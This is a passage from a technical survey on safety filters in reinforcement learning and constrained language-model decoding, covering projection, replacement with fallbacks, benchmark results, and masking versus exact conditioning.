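When the forbidden actions lie in the middle of the range, a small change in the proposed action can cause a large change in the projected one. Suppose a vehicle's steering command ranges from −1 to 1, and any value between −0.2 and 0.2 steers it into a tree. Projection changes a proposal of 0.01 to 0.2 and a proposal of −0.01 to −0.2, while a proposal of exactly 0 is equally close to both. If the agent's proposals hover around zero, the vehicle swerves left and right from one step to the next. A correct safety check still prevents the collision, but the ride is very rough and the vehicle may never get past the tree.

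*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) therefore assumes that the permitted set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two permitted actions stays inside it. Every proposal then has exactly one nearest permitted action. The paper considers the assumption mild because designers commonly use a convex set that fits inside the true one. In the tree example, though, a convex set can include only one side. If the designer keeps only the range from 0.2 to 1, a safe proposal of −0.9 becomes 0.2, on the other side of the tree.

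An empty permitted set has no nearest action, but simple clipping code can still return a command. In the earlier example with weak brakes, the lower limit (−5, from the brakes) is above the upper limit (−8, from the safety condition), and the clipping formula returns −5 for every proposal. Applying the limits in the opposite order, $\min(\max(a, l), u)$, always returns −8. Neither command satisfies both limits, so the software has to test for an empty set before it clips.

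Distance doesn't mean much for some actions, such as tool calls. A call that deletes `report_v1` differs by one character from a call that deletes `report_v2`. If only the second is permitted, moving to the nearest call deletes a file that nobody mentioned. A useful distance between tool calls would have to reflect how their consequences differ, and defining it would be most of the difficulty.

Clipping the numbers inside a call can cause similar problems. If an assistant may issue refunds of up to $50 and proposes one of $500, clipping produces a valid refund of $50, which the customer did not request and the company may not owe. Blocking the call and reporting why makes more sense. Projection suits quantities such as forces, speeds and voltages, where a small change in the number makes a small change in the world.

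### Safe but stuck

Even where distance is meaningful, projection can leave a robot stuck. Suppose a controller always steers a robot straight towards a goal, at a speed in metres per second equal to its distance from the goal in metres. A round obstacle of radius 1 m lies between the robot and the goal, with its centre 3 m from the goal. If the robot approaches exactly along the line through the obstacle's centre, it reaches the surface 4 m from the goal. The controller then outputs a velocity of 4 m/s straight into the obstacle. The nearest velocity that doesn't enter the obstacle is zero, so the robot stops, and it stays there because each later step repeats the same calculation.

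Control engineers call this an *undesired equilibrium*. With a round obstacle it is unstable, since a robot slightly off the line keeps a little sideways motion and slides around the obstacle. A wide flat wall across the robot's path is worse. The filtered robot slides along the wall in whichever direction brings it closer to the goal, so every robot that hits the wall ends up stopped at the point on it nearest the goal.

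Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, proved that such traps can occur even in linear systems with a single convex obstacle. They studied a related program that adds a condition for approaching the goal. For the plain filter, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, showed that all the undesired equilibria lie on the boundary of the safe set, at points where the original controller's motion is directed into the boundary so squarely that the correction cancels it entirely. Their locations don't depend on which barrier function describes the set, or on $\alpha$, so making the filter intervene earlier or later won't remove them.

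For two dimensions, Mestres and colleagues also found that a single bounded obstacle always creates an odd number of undesired equilibria, leaving aside degenerate cases. The unstable ones (saddle points) outnumber the stable ones by one, so the best possible result is a single saddle point, as with the round obstacle. Tuning can't remove it, because when the safe set has a hole, no smooth rule can bring the robot to the goal from every starting point. In practice a single saddle point is rarely serious, since a small disturbance usually pushes the robot off it.

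Filtered systems can also keep moving without ever reaching their goal. Mestres and colleagues constructed a three-dimensional system that circles forever on the surface of a spherical obstacle. The original controller would have brought it to rest at the goal.

Choi and colleagues' finding that a filter can keep $h$ positive while other variables grow without limit also applies to very simple systems. In *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems*, Kiss, Mestres and colleagues (2026) studied systems with two state variables, one input and one linear constraint. They worked out exactly when the filtered system always returns to its target. If it doesn't, the outcome depends on where it starts and on the filter's gain, the constant $\gamma$ in $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$. Below a critical gain of 0.2955 in their scaled units, one lightly damped system returns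 to its target only if it starts inside a certain closed curve. If it starts just outside, it moves further and further away without ever violating the constraint. At a higher gain, the closed curve disappears, but some safe starting points still don't lead back to the target.

Since $\alpha$ alone can't remove undesired equilibria, Chen and colleagues adjusted it together with the original controller and the distance weights. They simulated the filtered system from many starting points and trained these parameters to bring it close to the goal. The training kept the original controller stable at every step. In obstacle-avoidance simulations, this could remove the stable traps while the filter still enforced the safe set. They tested the method on linear systems with linear controllers. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) instead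 modifies the quadratic program itself and chooses its parameter so that the undesired equilibria either vanish or stay close to the goal.

### Why filtered agents learn less from their mistakes

With a filter in place, an agent can train on a real machine without executing a forbidden action. But reinforcement learning compares the results of different actions, and projection gives many different proposals the same result. For the two motors, (1.2, 0.9), (1.5, 1.2) and (0.95, 0.65) all become (0.9, 0.6). All three proposals earn the same reward, although (0.95, 0.65) was nearly permitted and (1.5, 1.2) was far from it. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*.

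If the earlier normal distribution has its mean at 3 instead, only about three draws in 100,000 fall below the limit of 1, and clipping sets all the others to exactly 1. Even if 0.5 would be a much better action, the agent almost never gets evidence of it.

*Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025), on training a walking robot to skateboard, warns that this can become a feedback loop. As the distribution widens, more sampled actions fall outside the range, and they have a large effect on the update even though the robot never executes them. The paper's solution was to use a beta distribution, which has no probability outside its range.

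The same work calls the learning signal biased if the algorithm assigns the clipped action's value to the original draw. Earlier proofs show that this pairing is correct for the system that actually runs, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) proves it for projection in general. The signal seems biased only relative to a hypothetical system that executes the out-of-range action. The drift can still be a practical problem, because an unbiased signal may be very noisy.

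Fujita and Maeda reduced the noise in policy gradient estimates when actions are clipped. A standard *policy gradient* method adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded draws more likely, using the slope of $\log p(a)$ at the exact value drawn. But if a draw exceeds the upper limit $u$, its exact value makes no difference, because clipping replaces it with $u$. Their method therefore uses the slope of $\log(1 - P(u))$, the logarithm of the total probability above the limit. They proved that the estimate remains unbiased and that its variance never increases, and the method generally learned better on simulated robots. It helps when some draws fall inside the range and some outside. If nearly all of them fall outside, there are still almost no differences between the executed actions to learn from.

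### Filtering the environment or the policy

A designer can treat the filter as part of the environment. The agent proposes any action, the filter corrects it, and the agent sees only the reward and the next state, so the learning algorithm needs no changes. *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) justifies ordinary clipping by arguing that the agent solves a new problem in which actions have no limits, and that clipping its best solution solves the original problem.

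The alternative is to make the projection the last layer of the policy's neural network. The training algorithm then calculates how a small change in the proposed action would change the executed action, and uses the result to update the policy.

Gros and colleagues showed in 2020 that carelessly combining projection with learning can lead an agent to choose a poor action. *Q-learning* estimates the long-term value of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the permitted range is −1 to 1 and the estimates are 10 for an action of 1.2, 2 for an action of 1, and 8 for −0.5. Projection moves the top choice, 1.2, to 1, which has an estimated value of only 2, although −0.5 is also permitted and has an estimated value of 8. The estimate of 10 may also be meaningless, because the agent has never executed a forbidden action. Gros and colleagues recommend searching only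 the permitted actions for the highest value.

For policies that output a single action, they found that the gradient is generally biased if the algorithm ignores the projection. The correction is a matrix that removes the part of the gradient the filter would cancel. With the two motors, this matrix is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising both proposals by 0.1 kW leaves the executed action unchanged, since $M$ maps (0.1, 0.1) to zero, but shifting 0.1 kW from one motor to the other changes it. The corrected gradient is accurate, but it does not show how far the proposal is outside the permitted set.

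Markgraf and colleagues compared the two designs in theory and in experiments, and proved that the best achievable performance is the same for both. For a common family of algorithms with random policies, the individual updates are also identical. The designs differ for deterministic policies, which output one action per state. These policies usually learn from a *critic*, a second network that estimates the long-term reward of each action, by shifting their actions in the direction that raises its estimate.

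If the filter is in the environment, a perfect critic gives the same estimate to all proposals that project to the same action, so its estimates are flat in the direction that leads back to the permitted set. A real critic's errors can leave some slope for the policy to follow. If the filter is in the policy, differentiating through the projection makes the gradient in that direction exactly zero, however good the critic is. At a corner of the permitted set, where several limits apply at once, the gradient is zero in more directions.

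The experiments covered balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a point robot past three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. Markgraf and colleagues trained a deterministic algorithm, TD3, seven times for each design and setting. They also tested remedies that penalise the distance between the proposal and the corrected action. These are its average returns, where values closer to zero are better:

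| Task | Filter in environment | With penalty | Filter in policy | With best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

Without remedies, putting the filter in the policy was clearly worse than the other design on three of the four tasks, and several training runs failed to converge. With remedies, it did as well or better on every task. The scores in the remedy columns are somewhat inflated, because each uses the best of four penalty weights. Results also varied a lot between runs, so the small difference on the quadrotor task is weak evidence that either design is better there.

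The remedies make distant proposals score worse than near ones again. In the environment design, the designer reduces the reward by the squared distance between the proposed action and the nearest permitted one. In the policy design, one option adds this squared distance directly to the training loss, which pulls proposals back to the edge of the permitted set but no further. Markgraf and colleagues proposed training a second critic to predict total future corrections, which can draw the policy into the interior of the set. This worked better on the three tasks where safe behaviour and good performance mostly coincide. The simpler loss did better on the navigation task, where the shortest path runs close to the obstacles and so the best action is often on the edge.

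A badly chosen penalty lowers performance but not safety, because the filter still corrects every forbidden proposal. On the pendulum, the largest penalty weight lowered the return in the environment design from −11.5 to −45.5. On the quadrotor, the same weight improved the return and cut the average number of corrections from 194 to 46. The agent without the penalty relied heavily on the filter and would probably fail quickly without it.

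Building the filter into the policy also made training 3 to 12 times slower, because each update requires differentiating through an optimisation problem. The slowdown was smallest for navigation, where the permitted set was simplest. Markgraf and colleagues consider the plain environment design a strong baseline, particularly when a good penalty weight is hard to find.

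## Blocking and replacing: checking an action and substituting a fallback

Projection has to search the permitted set for the action nearest to the proposal. A replacement filter needs to find only one permitted action. It executes the agent's proposal if the proposal passes the check, and otherwise discards it and executes a substitute, which may be nothing like what the agent proposed. In the notation of Krasowski and colleagues, the executed action is

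$$a^{\varphi} = \begin{cases} a, & \text{if } \varphi(s,a) = 1 \\ \psi(s), & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where the agent draws $a$ from its policy and $\psi(s)$ is a substitute that is known to pass the check. Either way the system executes a verified action, so the earlier induction argument still holds.

Let $q(s)$ be the probability that the agent's proposal fails the check, and let $\pi_r(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the filter picks $a$ as the substitute. The distribution over executed actions is then

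$$\pi_{\text{exec}}(a \mid s) = \varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s) + q(s)\,\pi_r(a \mid s).$$

The first term is the agent's distribution with the forbidden actions removed. The second term redistributes their probability according to a rule the designer chose.

Suppose a driving agent keeps its lane with probability 50%, moves left with probability 30% and moves right with probability 20%, and a filter blocks the move left because another car is in that lane. If the filter always substitutes keeping the lane, the car keeps its lane 80% of the time and moves right 20% of the time. If the filter instead picks one of the two permitted actions with equal probability, the figures are 65% and 35%. Neither method preserves the agent's original five-to-two ratio between keeping its lane and moving right.

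Replacement often changes behaviour more than clipping does. In the earlier example of a normal distribution with mean 0.8 and a permitted range from −1 to 1, about 34.5% of draws fall outside the range, and clipping them lowers the average action to 0.68. Replacing them with actions drawn uniformly from the permitted range lowers the average to 0.34, because the substitutes average zero.

### Choosing the substitute

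A fallback controller always substitutes the same action, such as full braking, in a given state. It takes little computation because the filter doesn't have to search for a replacement, and Krasowski and colleagues call it the only feasible option when there is too little time to compute the permitted set. But it moves all the probability the agent gave to forbidden actions onto one action. An agent that often proposes forbidden actions during training therefore repeatedly sees the results of braking and learns little about the alternatives.

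Substituting a random permitted action spreads that probability evenly over the permitted set, so the agent explores more of it. This randomness is less desirable after training. The car heading for the wall, for example, would brake at a rate that varied randomly between 2.85 and 5 m/s² every half-second.

Random replacement is easy if the filter can list the permitted actions. If it can't, it can draw from the whole action range and check each draw until one passes. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names this method and the fallback controller as the most common forms of replacement. If 8% of the range is permitted, the search takes 12.5 draws on average but can take far more, so the designer has to cap the number of draws and keep a fallback ready.

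Some filters use the agent's proposal to choose a replacement without solving a projection problem. In one method that Krasowski and colleagues survey, the filter samples several actions near the proposal and executes the closest one that passes the check. In the shielding work of Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent can submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked one that is permitted.

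A person can also choose the substitute, but people are slow. If the car coasted for two seconds while its driver decided, it would hit the wall. The machine therefore needs a verified fallback to use while it waits. People also make mistakes, so a hard guarantee requires the filter to check the person's choice too. This check must happen just before execution, because the state may have changed in the meantime. Human decisions work best for actions that can wait, such as many tool calls.

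### Doing nothing is also an action

When a filter blocks a forbidden action without replacing it, something still happens to the machine, so doing nothing has to pass the same check as any other action. Krasowski and colleagues point out that "taking no action" usually belongs to the action space, most often as a command of all zeros. For the car, a command of zero means coasting, and after half a second of coasting it can no longer stop in time. A drone with zero thrust falls. If the filter sends no command at all, the car's previous command stays in force, and that may have been full throttle.

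Stopping completely is often a better default. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) treats a fully stopped robot as safe, following an international standard for industrial robots. That assumption failed in one of the paper's simulated tasks, where a robot had to touch the correct button among several while avoiding moving obstacles. The correct button became forbidden at the moment of contact, so a robot that stopped there was breaking a rule. Thumm and colleagues had to leave the buttons out of their check. Their filter prevented every collision in this task, but the robots still touched forbidden buttons.

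### The 2023 benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement and projection with masking, which lets the agent choose only from permitted actions. In one simulated task, the agent balances an inverted pendulum by applying torque. In the other, it holds a quadrotor in position despite random disturbances. The quadrotor moves only in a vertical plane and has six state variables and two commands.

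The experiments used five common algorithms to train agents: TD3, SAC, DQN, and versions of PPO for continuous and discrete actions. Each configuration had ten training runs. All the filters used the same precomputed invariant set, so any differences came from how each filter corrected the agent's actions.

No agent with a safeguard violated the limits during or after training. Agents without one violated them during training on both tasks. In the quadrotor tests after training, the violation rate without a safeguard was 0.94 for continuous PPO, 0.95 for TD3, 0.96 for SAC and 0.00 for discrete PPO. On the pendulum, the unprotected agents also had a violation rate of zero in the final tests, and most methods earned nearly the same reward.

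The quadrotor task separated the methods more clearly. These are average rewards in the final tests without any penalty for interventions, where values closer to zero are better:

| Algorithm | No safeguard | Random replacement | Fallback replacement | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous PPO | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.27 | −0.31 |
| Discrete PPO | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.34 |
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.26 | −0.25 |
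| SAC | −0.88 | −0.15 | −0.21 | −0.20 |

Masking scored −0.16 with TD3, the best result for that algorithm. With continuous PPO it scored −0.43, worse than any of the filters in the table. With DQN, random replacement scored −0.05, projection −0.09 and masking −0.15. Replacement had the best average over all five algorithms.

The replacement filter also intervened less. With SAC, it changed 5% of the agent's actions, compared with 52% for projection. Krasowski and colleagues observed that projection tends to leave the system with a small set of permitted actions at the next step, so a few forbidden proposals in a row can shrink the set quickly. Small numerical errors sometimes left the projection problem without a solution, so the filter needed a backup.

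In a second comparison, the researchers subtracted a constant penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervened. The penalty raised the average reward over the four algorithms in the table by 0.03 to 0.05 for each type of filter. With discrete PPO, it cut the share of actions that projection changed from 46% to 2%, and the share that the fallback replaced from 41% to 1%. But with TD3 and random replacement, the share of replaced actions stayed at about 12%.

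In the benchmark, performance also depended on which action the algorithm learned from. Training discrete PPO on the random substitutes as if its policy had selected them lowered its reward from −0.13 to −0.42 and raised the share of actions the filter replaced from 2% to 82%. PPO assumes that its training data come from its current policy, but the substitutes did not.

### How far the benchmark generalises

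Both tasks ask the agent to hold a machine near a single point, with no obstacles to avoid. A random permitted command does little harm in these tasks because the agent can correct it at the next step. Krasowski and colleagues expect their results to carry over to real systems, since engineers often describe complicated machines with simple models plus a disturbance, but they say that stronger claims about the best method need further research.

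A later comparison, *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024), ranked the methods differently. It trained PPO agents on four tasks, using random replacement and up to three newer masking methods. On two quadrotor tasks, replacement and masking led to about the same reward. On a task where the agent had to steer around an obstacle to reach a goal, the average reward was −60 with replacement and between −20 and 19 with the masking methods. The gap was widest for a simulated two-legged walker with a cap on its total joint power, where the reward was 235 with replacement and 1,444 and 1,942 with the two masking methods tested.

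*Excluding the Irrelevant* suggests, based on the first three tasks, that masking outperforms replacement when the permitted set isn't too small. The set filled 70% of the action range in the obstacle task, compared with 25% to 28% in the quadrotor tasks. The walker doesn't fit this explanation, since only about 8% of its range was permitted. The type of task may matter more, because walking requires coordinated joint movements and a random command can ruin a stride.

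The 2023 masking method was also simple, requiring the permitted set to be a box with the same centre as the full action range. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that replacement works well for stabilising a machine, but weak evidence that it beats masking in general. Neither study shows which substitute is best. An energy-management study cited by Krasowski and colleagues found that a fallback outperformed random replacement, whereas most rows in the table show the reverse.

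### Abrupt braking and dependence on the filter

A filter that intervenes often can make a safe machine unpleasant to use. Thumm and colleagues describe sudden braking and high torques, which are uncomfortable for people and hard on the hardware. After a full stop, the robot also needs time to start moving again. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) discusses *chattering*, in which a controller repeatedly issues commands that would cross a limit and the filter blocks them, so the machine moves back and forth inefficiently.

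Chattering is likely when the controller was trained without the filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore filtered the agent's actions during training as well. They also penalised corrections and started each episode in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan. In experiments with a simulated quadrotor and a small real drone, these changes eliminated violations during training, improved final performance and reduced chattering.

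An agent trained with a filter but no penalty may come to depend on the filter, as in the earlier quadrotor experiment with projection. This doesn't matter as long as the filter stays in place. Penalizing each intervention makes the agent less dependent, but the right penalty size is hard to find. In the button task, Thumm and colleagues found that a penalty of 0.01 didn't change how often the filter intervened. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent prioritized avoiding interventions over the task, and its performance dropped sharply.

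The penalty can also grow with the size of the correction, like the one described earlier for projection. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results with this kind of penalty, and Markgraf and colleagues report that it often works better than a constant one. With random replacement, the size of the correction is partly random, since an action that is almost permitted can be replaced by a distant one. The distance to the nearest permitted action would be a fairer measure, but computing it requires a projection.

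Intervening earlier and more gently can also reduce emergency stops. In Thumm and colleagues' system, each of the agent's actions lasts for several control steps, and the filter checks every step. An action can therefore begin normally and trigger an emergency stop partway through. Their *proactive* methods check at the start whether the robot could complete the whole action and then stop safely. If it couldn't, proactive replacement tries random alternatives until one passes, while proactive projection shortens the planned movement so that the robot stops before the obstacle. If neither finds a suitable action, the robot receives a neutral command, and the original filter still protects it.

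In tests on a simulated robot arm working near a person, the original filter triggered an emergency stop in 2.5% of the agent's steps, and in up to 7.5% early in training. Both proactive methods reduced this to about 0.25%. Replacement did not reduce performance, while projection reduced it slightly. In the mobile-robot tasks, proactive replacement helped less because it often found no suitable alternative.

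A designer can also train the filter to interfere less. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a reward with a fixed penalty for each violation and another penalty that grows with the square of the size of the filter's correction. This reward discourages violations but doesn't rule them out, so a hard guarantee requires verifying the trained filter separately.

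### When filtering costs nothing in the long run

Many researchers assume that a filter limits how well an agent can eventually perform. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that a sufficiently permissive filter doesn't. They define a *perfect* filter $\Phi$ by two conditions, which must hold in every state from which safety can be maintained:

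$$\Phi(s,a) \in \mathbb{A}_s(s) \ \text{ for every proposal } a, \qquad \Phi(s,a) = a \ \text{ for every } a \in \mathbb{A}_s(s).$$

Here $\mathbb{A}_s(s)$ is the set of truly safe actions. The first condition means the filter never executes an unsafe action, and the second means it never changes a safe one.

The theorem makes three claims about an agent that trains with such a filter:

- The system stays safe throughout training, whatever the agent proposes.
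- A learning algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on ordinary problems of this type also converges on the filtered problem.
- If the learned policy is optimal for the filtered problem, then the policy and filter together perform as well as the best policy that never violates safety.

The third claim follows from the definition of a perfect filter. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the long-term reward for executing $a$ and acting optimally afterwards. Then

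$$\max_{a \in \mathbb{A}} Q\big(s, \Phi(s,a)\big) = \max_{a \in \mathbb{A}_s(s)} Q(s,a).$$

The left side is the best the agent can do by proposing any action. Every proposal leads to a safe action, and the agent can propose any safe action and have it executed unchanged, so the left side equals the best the agent can do with safe actions alone. This holds whichever safe action is substituted, so it covers both projection and replacement with a fixed fallback. It also holds for random substitutes, because their average reward can't exceed that of the best safe action.

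The theorem assumes that training starts in a state from which safety can be maintained, that rewards are bounded, and that the dynamics, rewards and filter don't change over time. The same filter must stay in place after training. The result concerns only what the agent eventually achieves, so action aliasing can still slow its learning. The theorem also doesn't give an algorithm a convergence guarantee it didn't already have.

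An overly strict filter violates the second condition. Suppose a warehouse robot can reach its destination in 10 seconds through a narrow aisle or in 30 seconds by going around. The aisle is safe, but the check can't verify this because its model overestimates how far the robot might drift. The filter replaces every action that would take the robot into the aisle, so the agent settles on the 30-second route, however long it trains. The robot remains safe, and learning can still converge, but only to the best policy the check can verify.

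A strict filter does not reduce performance if it allows every action an optimal safe policy would take. Designers can rarely confirm this in advance, and computing the full set of safe actions is intractable for most robots.

Oh and colleagues therefore tested approximate filters on a simulated car with 40 to 72 sensor readings, depending on the task. The car had to reach a goal among pillars in one task and drive quickly around a circle inside a square wall in the other. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback, and accepted the action only if the car came to a safe stop. It allowed no violations in five training runs per task. Another filter used a neural network's estimate of whether the state was safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two learning methods without a filter.

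With either filter, the agents' final rewards were at least as high as those of the unfiltered agents. In the circle task, agents trained with the simulation-based filter also learned faster and earned higher rewards, probably because they spent less time driving into the wall. Neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense, so the experiments show only that the filters were permissive enough for these two tasks. The simulation-based filter also had a simulator of the car's actual environment, whereas a filter on a real robot has only an approximate model.

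## Sampling only permitted actions: masking, rejection and conditioning

A replacement filter moves the probability of forbidden actions wherever the designer's rule sends it. *Conditioning* gives it back to the permitted actions, in proportion to what the agent already gave them. If $p(s)$ is the total probability that the policy gives to permitted actions in state $s$, the conditioned policy is

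$$\pi_C(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid s)/p(s), & \text{if } a \in \mathbb{A}_\varphi(s) \\ 0, & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the lane-changing example, the forbidden move left had a probability of 30%, so $p = 0.7$. The conditioned agent keeps its lane 71.4% of the time and moves right 28.6% of the time. This preserves the original five-to-two ratio, which both replacement rules changed.

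For a normal distribution with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.5, the probability $p$ that a sample falls between −1 and 1 is about 0.655. Conditioning removes the part of the curve outside this range and divides the height of the rest by 0.655. The mean falls to about 0.52, compared with 0.68 under clipping and 0.34 under random replacement. The resulting distribution has no spike at the limit.

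### The closest permitted distribution

Conditioning changes the policy less than any other method that executes only permitted actions, if the change is measured by *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For two distributions $q$ and $\pi$, this is

$$D(q \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a q(a) \log \frac{q(a)}{\pi(a)}.$$

It is zero if the two are identical, and large if $q$ often picks actions that $\pi$ rarely picks.

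Let $q$ be any distribution that gives forbidden actions zero probability. For permitted actions, $\pi(a) = p\,\pi_C(a)$, and substituting this into the definition gives

$$D(q \,\|\, \pi) = D(q \,\|\, \pi_C) - \log p.$$

The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero only if $q = \pi_C$. The smallest possible divergence is therefore $-\log p$, and only conditioning achieves it. For the driving agent, the minimum is 0.357 (with natural logarithms). Replacing the forbidden move with a random permitted one gives 0.366, and always replacing it with keeping the lane gives 0.376.

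Individual actions can change a lot even when the divergence is small. Conversely, clipping moves each action as little as possible, but its divergence from the bell curve is infinite because it puts a third of the probability on one exact value, which has zero probability under the curve. The size of the move usually matters more for a motor command, but for a choice from a menu, the probabilities may be the only thing to preserve.

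### Redrawing until an action passes

*Rejection sampling* conditions the policy on permitted actions without calculating the conditional probabilities. The system draws actions from the policy until one passes the check, then executes only that one. On each draw, the chance of stopping with a particular permitted action $a$ is $\pi(a)$ and the chance of stopping at all is $p$, so the final action is $a$ with probability $\pi(a)/p$.

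Rejection sampling takes $1/p$ draws on average, or 1.53 for the normal distribution above. Since the divergence is $-\log p$, this average grows exponentially with the divergence, as *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) points out. The number of draws also varies. In this example, the first ten draws all fail for about 1 in 40,000 commands, or roughly once every quarter of an hour for a controller issuing fifty commands a second. Rejection sampling therefore needs the same cap and fallback as random replacement when there is a deadline.

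Rejection sampling becomes impractical if the agent rarely produces anything permitted. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked the language model Llama 3.1 8B to write test scripts for the SQLite database program in a prescribed format. Only 2 of 500 attempts fitted the format, so each valid script would take about 250 attempts.

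### Masking one choice, then many

If the agent chooses from a list, the system can check every option first. *Masking* sets the score of each forbidden option to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives it probability zero and rescales the other probabilities. For a single choice, this is exactly the same as conditioning the agent's distribution on the option being permitted, and it needs no redraws. Unlike rejection sampling, masking requires access to the agent's probabilities, and checking a whole vocabulary for every token can be slow. Another exact method draws an option, checks it, and, if it fails, removes it from the list and draws again. According to *Fast Controlled Generation*, this method is never slower than masking and often much faster.

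A language model generates an action one token at a time, so a mask has to allow or block each token before the rest of the action exists. In *grammar-constrained decoding*, a grammar defines the permitted set through formal rules, such as those for valid database queries. The mask allows a token if at least one valid string begins with the text so far plus that token. It allows the end marker only if the text is already valid. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove that every finished output is then valid, because the text can still be completed into a valid string after each step. The proof does not cover outputs that a length limit cuts off.

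The guarantee holds, but the distribution differs from the conditioned one. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with five-bit strings, and the version here swaps the ones and zeros. A string that starts with 1 must be all 1s, while a string that starts with 0 can continue in any way. The 17 valid strings are therefore 11111 and the 16 that start with 0. Without a mask, the model picks each bit with equal probability, so all 32 strings are equally likely. Conditioning should give each valid string a probability of 1/17.

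At the first bit the mask blocks nothing, because both 0 and 1 can begin a valid string. The model picks 1 half the time, and the mask then forces every later bit to be 1. It therefore outputs 11111 half the time, instead of 1 time in 17 as it would under conditioning. Each of the other valid strings gets probability 1/32. The divergence from the original model is 1.39, compared with 0.63 for conditioning.

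The same thing happens with real models. Li, Li and Li (2025), in *AdapTrack*, describe a programmer who needs the rank of a matrix and has PyTorch 2.0. A model gave 57.4% of its probability to `matrix_rank`, the function's old name, 19.2% to `linalg.matrix_rank`, its correct new name, and 0.2% to `matrix_power`, which exists but computes something else. The mask allowed the model to begin with `matrix`, since several valid names do. Once the model had written `matrix_`, the mask blocked `rank`, and the most likely remaining continuation was `power`. As a result, the model produced `matrix_power` 57.7% of the time and the correct name 20.1% of the time. Conditioning would have raised the correct name to at least 45%, because removing `matrix_rank` leaves less than 43% of the original probability, and the correct name holds 19.2%.

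### The correction

The mask asks whether a valid completion exists. It would need to ask how likely the model is to write one. Let $h(y)$ be the probability that the unrestricted model, continuing from the partial text $y$, ends up with a valid output. By Bayes' rule, the conditioned probability of the next token $v$ is

$$\pi_C(v \mid y) = \pi(v \mid y)\,\frac{h(yv)}{h(y)}.$$

Mathematicians call this a *Doob h-transform*. When the fractions for all the tokens of a valid output are multiplied together, everything cancels except the first denominator, which is the model's total probability of a valid output. Each valid output's new probability is therefore its original probability divided by that total, which is its conditional probability given that the output is valid.

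In the five-bit example, every continuation of 0 is valid, so $h(0) = 1$. After a 1, the model has to pick four more 1s by chance, so $h(1) = 1/16$. Multiplying the original probabilities of one half by these values gives a ratio of 16 to 1, so the model should start with 1 with probability $1/17$. No further correction is needed after the first bit.

Alpay and Senturk prove that masking agrees with conditioning at a given step exactly when $h$ is the same for every allowed token. Otherwise, the divergence is at most the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest values of $h$. In the example, the ratio is 16, which gives a bound of 2.77, and the actual divergence is 0.75. Masking distorts the model's distribution little when the model would finish correctly whichever allowed token it writes next, and most when some allowed tokens lead towards text that the mask will later block.

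Computing $h$ exactly is hard. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ ways to continue a text by twenty tokens, and the probability of each token depends on everything before it. Some researchers replace the language model with a simpler statistical model, only for computing $h$. This makes the sum tractable, but its accuracy depends on how closely the simpler model matches the language model, and the usual versions can't handle grammars with unlimited nesting.

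As with the tokens of a text, conditioning each action in a run separately doesn't produce the distribution of runs in which the original agent happened to stay within its limits. Often no method of choosing actions could reproduce that distribution, because it also favors runs in which the agent was lucky. For example, among runs in which a careless driver avoids a crash, other cars get out of the way unusually often, and no rule for choosing the driver's actions can reproduce that luck.

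### Learning from dead ends

One family of methods starts by assuming that $h = 1$ for every allowed prefix, as ordinary masking does, and corrects this estimate as it generates text. Whenever some continuations of the current text are invalid, the software subtracts their probability from its estimate for every earlier prefix of that text. The estimates start too high and fall towards the true values. In the five-bit example, a first output of 11111 would expose all the dead ends after an initial 1, and the next output would be sampled with the right probabilities.

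The best-known method of this kind, ASAp, applies what it learns only to later outputs. It can need thousands of samples before it begins to converge, and it can get worse before then. On the SQLite task, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that 100 samples from ASAp were further from the conditioned distribution than samples from plain masking. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp works well if a few errors account for most of the probability of invalid output. If there are many different errors, ASAp has to discover each one separately, and the number of errors grows exponentially with the length of the text.

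*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) uses the same kind of record to speed up rejection sampling. After an invalid attempt, the method restarts from the beginning and avoids all the invalid prefixes revealed by that attempt. The accepted outputs follow the conditioned distribution exactly, but the time needed to get one is random. In a small test by Özgü and colleagues, the method still rejected 44% to 62% of its attempts.

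### Proposing and accepting changes

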